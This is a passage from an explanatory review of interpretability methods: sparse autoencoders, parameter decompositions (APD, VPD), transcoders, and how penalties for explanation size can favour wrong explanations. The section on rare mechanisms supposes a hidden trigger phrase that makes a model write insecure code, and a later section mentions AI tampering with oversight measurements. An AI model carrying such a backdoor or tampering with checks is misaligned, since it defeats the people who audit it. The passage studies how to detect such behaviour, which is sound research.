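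Larger blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing the same 40 directions individually out of 4,000 takes 319 bits. But larger blocks also require more values to be sent for each active block. The total number of bits was lowest for blocks of two to four directions.

*Structuring Sparsity* also bases the acceptable error on what the activations are for, which is easier to defend than choosing a round number. The paper degraded DINOv3's activations step by step and measured how well simple classifiers still worked on them. Image classification hardly suffered until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance, while depth estimation could lose only about 10%. The paper uses these two limits as its error allowances.

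### Decomposing parameters

A sparse autoencoder describes what a network represents but not how its parameters compute it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which writes the network's full list of parameters as a sum of components. Each component is as long as the original list, and the aim is for a few simple ones to be enough on any given input. The loss is

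loss = parameter error + β × output error + α × complexity.

- **Parameter error** is the squared difference between the original parameters and the sum of all the components. Braun and colleagues call this term faithfulness, but it concerns the parameters and not a circuit's behavior.
- **Output error**, the minimality term, measures how far the output moves when the network runs with only the components that matter most for the input. The researcher fixes how many of these to keep, on average.
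- **Complexity**, the simplicity term, approximates the total rank of the components in use. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output, and a matrix of rank r does this for r directions.

The loss is derived from a description length. With C components, describing each active one takes log₂ C bits to identify it plus α bits per unit of rank. When α = 0, rank adds no bits, so the shortest description merges everything into one component, the original network, which is the whole-network hypothesis again. As α approaches infinity, every component ends up with rank one. Braun and colleagues therefore describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition.

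In practice they set the weights separately for each of their toy networks.

| Toy network | Parameter error | Output error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features stored in 2 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features stored in 10 dimensions | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 functions in one layer of 50 neurons | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 functions in two layers of 25 neurons | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 functions in a hand-coded network | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |

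The complexity weight ranges from 0.7 to 10 times the weight on output error. Braun and colleagues report that these weights significantly influenced the results and that APD often needed extensive tuning to find the correct solution. They could recognize the correct solution because they knew what each toy network computed, which researchers don't know for a real language model.

APD found nearly the right components in the two smallest trained networks. Their directions had average cosine similarities above 0.99 with the true ones, but their magnitudes were 7–11% too small. Braun and colleagues suspect that this happened because the complexity term conflicted with the output term, much as the penalty on feature strengths shrinks the features of an autoencoder.

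The number of components allowed to be active also affected the decomposition. In the one-layer network with 100 functions, inputs used one function on average. Allowing 1.28 components per input spread some functions over several components, while allowing exactly 1 caused more components to contain two functions.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the fixed number with a penalty. Its pieces are rank-one matrices called subcomponents, and a trained function estimates each subcomponent's importance on each input, from 0 to 1. Training penalizes higher importance values. It also scales down the less important subcomponents by random amounts and penalizes any resulting change in the output. The loss has three coefficients, and the paper gives heuristics for choosing them.

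### VPD on a language model

The interpretability company Goodfire developed the next version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD's loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalizes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | Subcomponents that don't add up to the original matrices | 10,000,000 |
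| Random ablation | Changes in the output when unimportant subcomponents are scaled down at random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial ablation | The same, with an optimizer looking for the most damaging scaling | 0.5 |
| Importance | Each subcomponent needed at a position in the text | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Subcomponents needed at many positions | 0.0001 |

Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share one subcomponent, and the importance term does not favor separating them. The last term, the frequency term, does. It adds s × log₂(1 + s), multiplied by a coefficient, for a subcomponent needed at s positions in a batch. Before the coefficient is applied, a subcomponent needed at 500 positions adds about 4,484, while two needed at 250 positions each add about 3,986 together, so splitting the subcomponent reduces the term. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the formula partly by description length, because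 a network needs more precise values for parameters that it uses more often, but they arrived at it largely by trial and error.

The coefficients differ widely because the terms have different units. At the end of training, parameter error contributed about 24 to the total loss, the two ablation terms 0.41 and the two sparsity terms 0.22. Together, the sparsity terms add an average penalty of 0.0002 + 0.0001 × log₂(1 + s) for each use of a subcomponent. The penalty is 0.0003 per use for a subcomponent needed at a single position in the batch (s = 1) and about 0.0012 for one needed at 1,000 positions.

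Bushnaq and colleagues set the coefficients by experiment. They advise keeping both ablation coefficients at 0.5, starting the frequency coefficient at half the importance coefficient, and raising the coefficient on parameter error tenfold at a time until the subcomponents together reproduce the model almost exactly. The importance coefficient needs the most care, because setting it too high makes the output poor and setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active. The researcher judges the result mainly by the error under adversarial ablation and by L0, which should be well below the rank of the original matrices.

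The decomposition used about 10,000 of its 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 active at each position. The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the subcomponents it was 2.72, and with only the active ones it was 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the increase of 0.23 is as large as the model's improvement over the rest of training.

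The adversarial results were weaker. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues want better but not perfect robustness. Inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, and an unrestricted adversary could keep all the noise that pushes the output in one direction and remove the rest. Nearly everything would then count as important, which would rule out any short description.

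They also propose a way to avoid fixing the balance. Future versions could estimate how faithful a description must be before it needs to include each subcomponent. A single decomposition would then provide both short, rough descriptions and long, accurate ones.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in loss. Because transcoder features and VPD subcomponents differ in kind, they measured size in three ways: active pieces per module, active pieces per reconstructed layer, and active parameters. By all three measures, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders of the same size.

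This comparison favored VPD because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD's lead disappeared. The best of them raised the loss by 0.18 with 32 active features per layer and by about 0.23 with 16, while VPD raised it by about 0.42.

But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they had trained in. For those trained on the original model's activations at every layer, the increase in loss rose to between 2.9 and 3.5 when their inputs already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. Part of the transcoders' advantage on the curve therefore came from adapting to one test, not from reproducing each layer's computation.

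The ablation terms also guard against fake decompositions that don't show up as fake on a plot of fidelity against L0. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table with one invented component for every input, each of which gives the right output on that input alone, plus one more component that makes the sum equal the original parameters. Its L0 is 1 and its output is perfect, but it fails under VPD because switching on any combination of unimportant components must not harm the output, and switching on thousands of the invented ones would ruin it.

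Researchers disagree about how to train for this. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adds a term that scales each subcomponent by exactly its estimated importance, and reports that this helps training converge. Bushnaq and colleagues leave that term out because they found that including it makes reconstruction almost perfect on the same measure, so the measure can no longer be used to tell whether the decomposition has captured the model's computation.

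In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) drop the ablation terms, whose effects they found to be mixed or negative. Their method ties each subcomponent to a feature of the activations, uses BatchTopK to fix L0 at 32 instead of penalizing importance, and trains on the output of the matrix being decomposed. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To measure how coherent the subcomponents were, they had a language model pick out the one text in five that didn't belong. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, it was right 62% of the time with their method and 20% with VPD, which is no better than guessing.

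VPD did much better than chance in its developers' own tests on the smaller model, so the result may mainly show how hard VPD is to train in deeper networks. Cao and colleagues improved VPD by adding their local training signal, which supports this reading. Their test also measures whether a piece is active on similar texts, not whether inactive pieces can be removed without harm, which is the purpose of VPD's ablation terms.

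### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism may involve several matrices, but each VPD subcomponent belongs to only one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents afterward, using the same description length that Braun and colleagues derived. The cost of a grouping is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions that need group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. The first part is the cost of naming the active groups to someone who already has the full list. The second is the cost of sending the matrices themselves to someone who wants to understand a single input. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group, merges pairs, and selects the stage at which further merging stops reducing the cost.

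The weight α now has a meaning that a researcher can use. Suppose two subcomponents are needed equally often, and a fraction q of the positions that need one also need the other. Separately, they cost 2s(log₂ k + α). Merged, they are active at (2 − q)s positions and cost log₂ k + 2α at each. Merging is cheaper if

α < q/(1 − q) × (log₂ k)/2.

With 10,000 groups, α = 1 merges pairs that occur together more than 13% of the time, and α = 20 merges only those above 75%. α therefore sets how often two pieces must occur together to count as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully. They rarely used the groups, because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

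### Parameters or computation

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find short descriptions of activations, and VPD to find short descriptions of the parameters needed to process an input. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn the input into the output, including the nonlinear ones.

A short list of parameters can still describe a complicated computation. Suppose two decompositions each use 200 subcomponents on an input, but in one the subcomponents feed separate neurons, while in the other they all feed the same neurons, whose nonlinear response depends on all of them at once. The second is much harder to follow, even though both have the same L0 and rank. VPD's graphs of how subcomponents influence one another don't explain these nonlinear steps either.

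Braun and colleagues point out that two networks may perform essentially the same computation, one within a single layer and the other across several. The second network may have a higher total rank, so APD would penalize it more even though its computation is no more complicated.

Bushnaq and colleagues regard the rank limit and the frequency term as proxies for computational simplicity, and see no reason to think they are the best ones. Nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so they leave what to penalize as an open problem.

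## When does charging for size favor a wrong explanation?

A penalty for size stops the whole network from getting the best score as an explanation of itself, but it can also make a false explanation score higher than a true one. The clearest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders.

### Too few active features

*Sparse but Wrong* tests the effect on artificial activations built from known features. The simplest test has five features at right angles, each active on 40% of inputs, so the correct L0 is 2. The first feature tends to be active with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers started a second autoencoder from the correct dictionary but limited its L0 to 1.8, and training mixed some of the first feature into the vectors for each of the other four. When the correlations were negative, training mixed in a negative amount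 of the first feature, and when there was no correlation, the vectors stayed correct.

A smaller case from the paper's proof shows why. Suppose there are two features of strength 1, and only one dictionary vector can be active at a time. The first feature appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%.

- With the correct dictionary, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both appear. The average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.
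- If the first vector points halfway between the two features, the autoencoder reconstructs the pairs exactly and has an error of 0.5 when the first feature appears alone. The average is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Mixing the features halves the error. In a larger test with 50 features and a correct L0 of 11, the researchers set L0 to 5 and compared a trained autoencoder with one that had the true features as its dictionary. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, and the one with the true features had an error of 4.88. Both have the same L0, so the correct dictionary scores worse whatever weight is placed on L0.

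This is a reason to set the penalty for size correctly rather than remove it. Features also became mixed when L0 was too high, at 18, but many were still correct, whereas at 5 every dictionary vector was affected. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training recovered the correct features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong.

The researchers also propose a way to detect a bad L0 without knowing the true features. Dictionary vectors that share pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, so they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In autoencoders for two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 was low. The autoencoders did best on a set of over 100 classification tasks that use only a few features at a time when L0 was about 200,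 just above the range where the average rose. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the artificial results, because nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. For one Gemma layer, the average similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0, so this measure is better for ruling out a very low L0 than for choosing an exact one. A single limit also may not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's features seemed active too often and others not often enough. A penalty may handle this better than a fixed count. In the artificial data, autoencoders that learned a separate threshold for each feature settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty weights.

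Feature absorption is a related distortion, in which an autoencoder becomes sparser by merging a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for dogs. Both should be active on a text about dogs, but the autoencoder can add the animal direction to the dog feature and leave the animal feature off. This lowers the number of active features from 2 to 1 without changing the reconstruction. Any positive charge for active features therefore favors this version, even though its "animal" feature is now active only for animals other than dogs.

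The error here comes from how size is measured. If 5% of tokens concern dogs and 5% concern other animals, there are three possible patterns of active features, with the same probabilities in both dictionaries. An efficient code for the whole pattern therefore takes 0.57 bits per token for either dictionary. A code that treats each feature separately takes 0.76 bits for the correct dictionary and 0.57 for the distorted one, because in the correct dictionary it encodes the animal feature separately even when the dog feature already implies it.

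### Mechanisms that rarely matter

A mechanism that a network rarely uses adds little to average fidelity, but its size counts in full. Suppose a circuit of 100 edges reproduces a network perfectly on 99% of inputs and fails completely on the other 1%, which the network handles with a separate mechanism of 20 edges.

| Circuit | Edges | Average fidelity | Score at w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rare mechanism | 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
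| With the rare mechanism | 120 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The incomplete circuit wins. In general, a mechanism repays its cost only if

q × d > w × s,

where q is the share of inputs that use it, d is the gain in fidelity on those inputs, and s is its size. Here the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.02, so the network would have to use the mechanism on more than 2% of inputs.

Now suppose the mechanism makes a model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, on one input in a million. Including its 20 edges in the explanation improves the score only if w is below 0.00000005. At that weight, the charge for all 32,000 or so edges of GPT-2 small would total 0.0016, so the score would hardly differ from fidelity alone. Fidelity alone is not much safer, because 10,000 randomly chosen inputs have a 99% chance of not including the phrase. A high score of either kind is therefore poor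 evidence that a model has no rare, dangerous behavior.

Researchers can change the test inputs instead of the penalty. If half the inputs contained the phrase, the mechanism would raise average fidelity by 0.5, far more than its penalty of 0.02. But they would first have to suspect that the phrase mattered. Redwood Research hoped that improved versions of causal scrubbing could help settle arguments about failures too rare for random sampling to find. It acknowledged, however, that the method can only run tests that its dataset allows.

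Scores in bits are less likely to reject a rarely used mechanism, because they add up the savings over all the data. A mechanism that takes 200 bits to describe and saves 5 bits per use makes up for its length after 40 uses. That takes about 4,000 inputs if the network uses the mechanism on 1% of them, and about 40 million if it uses it on one in a million.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives evidence that autoencoders also miss rare features in practice. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and L0, which was 20. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among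 the most common.

The same three types recovered almost nothing even when every feature was equally common, so rarity was not the only difficulty. The result shows that a correct L0 isn't enough. *Sparse but Wrong* had only 50 features in 100 dimensions, which made them much easier to separate.

A size penalty also tends to remove backup components, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because they may not matter on any ordinary input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in this field, gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A matches the network on every input, and so does a circuit with only B. Any penalty per node therefore favors a one-node circuit over the correct two-node circuit. The two one-node circuits also score the same, because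 swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

The paper's solution is to require that the explanation also predict the network's output under interventions. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. If 0 and 1 are equally common inputs, and a tenth of the tests set A to 1 while another tenth set B to 1, either one-node circuit is wrong on 5% of the tests. Adding the second node then improves the score if w is below 0.05. The researcher in this example already knows which node to set, but finding the interventions that expose a backup in a large network is an unsolved problem.

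### What a short explanation can lack

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory virtues framework collects properties that they argue make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science, including those of Thomas Kuhn and David Deutsch. The table lists the main virtues and whether a score that combines fidelity and length measures them.

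| Virtue | Meaning | Measured by fidelity and length? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the data used to develop the explanation | Yes |
| Simplicity | Has few parts, a short description or a short program | Yes, in the chosen unit |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts new data | Only if the test uses new data |
| Precision | Makes narrow predictions that rule out other possibilities | Not directly |
| Unification | Connects separate observations, beyond predicting each one alone | Only if one explanation covers them all |
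| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about neural networks | No |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse if someone makes small changes | Partly |

An explanation must also be valid before it is compared with others, and a charge for length tests none of the requirements for validity. The explanation has to refer to real parts of the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make predictions that could turn out false.

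Ayonrinde and Jaburi are not opposed to charging for size. They count simplicity among the three most important virtues, along with fruitfulness and being hard to vary, and complain that current methods neglect it. Their definition of "hard to vary" is itself a length-penalized score. An explanation qualifies if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Some sparse autoencoder features may fail this test, because they help reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the model's output. A researcher could change them without affecting the behavior being explained.

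Circuits do poorly on unification because researchers usually study one task at a time. Suppose two tasks each have a 60-edge circuit, and these circuits share 50 edges. Each task also has a 55-edge circuit that shares no edges with the other task's circuits. If all four are equally faithful, a researcher who scores each task separately will choose the two 55-edge circuits, for a total of 110 edges. Scoring the tasks together and counting shared edges once favors the overlapping circuits, which have 70 edges in total. Charging once for shared parts would therefore reward some unification, but not a general law about which circuits networks tend to learn.

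Making an explanation smaller also doesn't guarantee that people can follow it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. Cutting a circuit from 4,000 edges to 400 could greatly improve its score but still leave it far above that limit.

According to the same paper, many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers select for both fidelity and minimality. The paper accepts simplicity as a reasonable preference but recommends reporting all the equally good explanations when the evidence can't separate them. This is more honest than publishing whichever circuit the search happened to find, though the set could be too large to list. The simplest explanation may also depend on the reference class used to count bits.

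### Scores on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that interpretability needs a similar control. A researcher should apply the same method to networks of the same design with random parameters, which have learned nothing. If r of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

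p = (1 + r)/(B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The paper demonstrates the control on probes, which read information from activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore gives the network credit for information that was already in its input.

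The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the randomized models as for the trained ones, especially when the models were large. As a further control, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

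Heap and colleagues used an L0 of 32 for both trained and random models in their main experiments, so a charge for active features would not have distinguished them. A low L0 and a good reconstruction show that the activations have a sparse description, but not that training produced the structure. Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself may have sparse structure, such as words that appear only occasionally, which a random network preserves or even amplifies. If so, the autoencoder could be correctly describing structure that the random network never learned.

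The usual scores did not capture one difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models mostly kept responding to only one token or a few. A researcher who wants evidence of learned structure can therefore look for properties like this, or report how much a trained network's score exceeds a random network's at the same size.

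Random networks are one useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomizing one block of layers, rotating the activations, shuffling the labels or using a checkpoint from early in training. Each tests a different alternative. Size-matched random circuits can't replace these controls, because they come from the same trained network. Several of the controls need no retraining, so there is little reason to leave them out. Passing them is still only a minimum requirement, as the paper acknowledges. They can expose a method that finds structure everywhere, like the nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues, but they can't show that a particular explanation is right.

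### Judging explanations by their use

Some researchers would rather judge an explanation by what it lets people do. In a review under Redwood Research's post on causal scrubbing, Shlegeris argues that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, and that interpretability research won't be able to. If so, a better measure of fidelity has little value. Shlegeris recommends using practical tasks to evaluate methods that rely on a model's internals. One such task is getting good results from a strong model when only a weaker supervisor is available to train it. Another is detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

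A reply to the review was more positive about small models, where causal scrubbing had supported some explanations, including one of how a network does modular arithmetic. But the reply agreed that one reason few people had adopted the method was that it tended to give explanations poor scores.

Practical tests have since become more popular. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how a research team moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and toward tasks with measurable results that stand in for safety problems. Such tests can reveal errors that measures of fidelity and size miss. The classification tasks in *Sparse but Wrong* showed that a low L0 was harmful, although plots of reconstruction against L0 did not reveal this. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to successfully predict inputs on which the model would make mistakes.

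However, a practical test can also be too easy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones, some with completely fixed dictionary vectors or activation patterns. On classification with a few features, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. On editing one fact in a model without disturbing others, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Success at editing therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, which should matter to anyone who wants to know how the model works, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to edit it. Practical tests need random controls as much as other scores do.

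Safety tasks also can't easily guide a search. An algorithm looking for a circuit in GPT-2 small has to decide whether to keep each of about 32,000 edges, and running a full safety task after every decision would be far too slow. A search needs a score that responds to small changes and is quick to compute. If researchers optimized for the task directly, they might find an explanation that works only on that task.

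Shlegeris's earlier proposal to search with one score and judge the result by a practical task avoids much of this difficulty. Shlegeris compares this to language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by whether they can write plausible text. A size penalty could then remain part of the search even if its weight had no deeper justification, because the task would show whether that weight had produced a useful explanation.

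The arrangement requires a suitable task. *Sparse but Wrong* notes that researchers who study biology and chemistry models may have no labeled benchmarks for testing features. For them, a measure such as the similarity between dictionary vectors may be the only practical way to tell that an autoencoder is too sparse.
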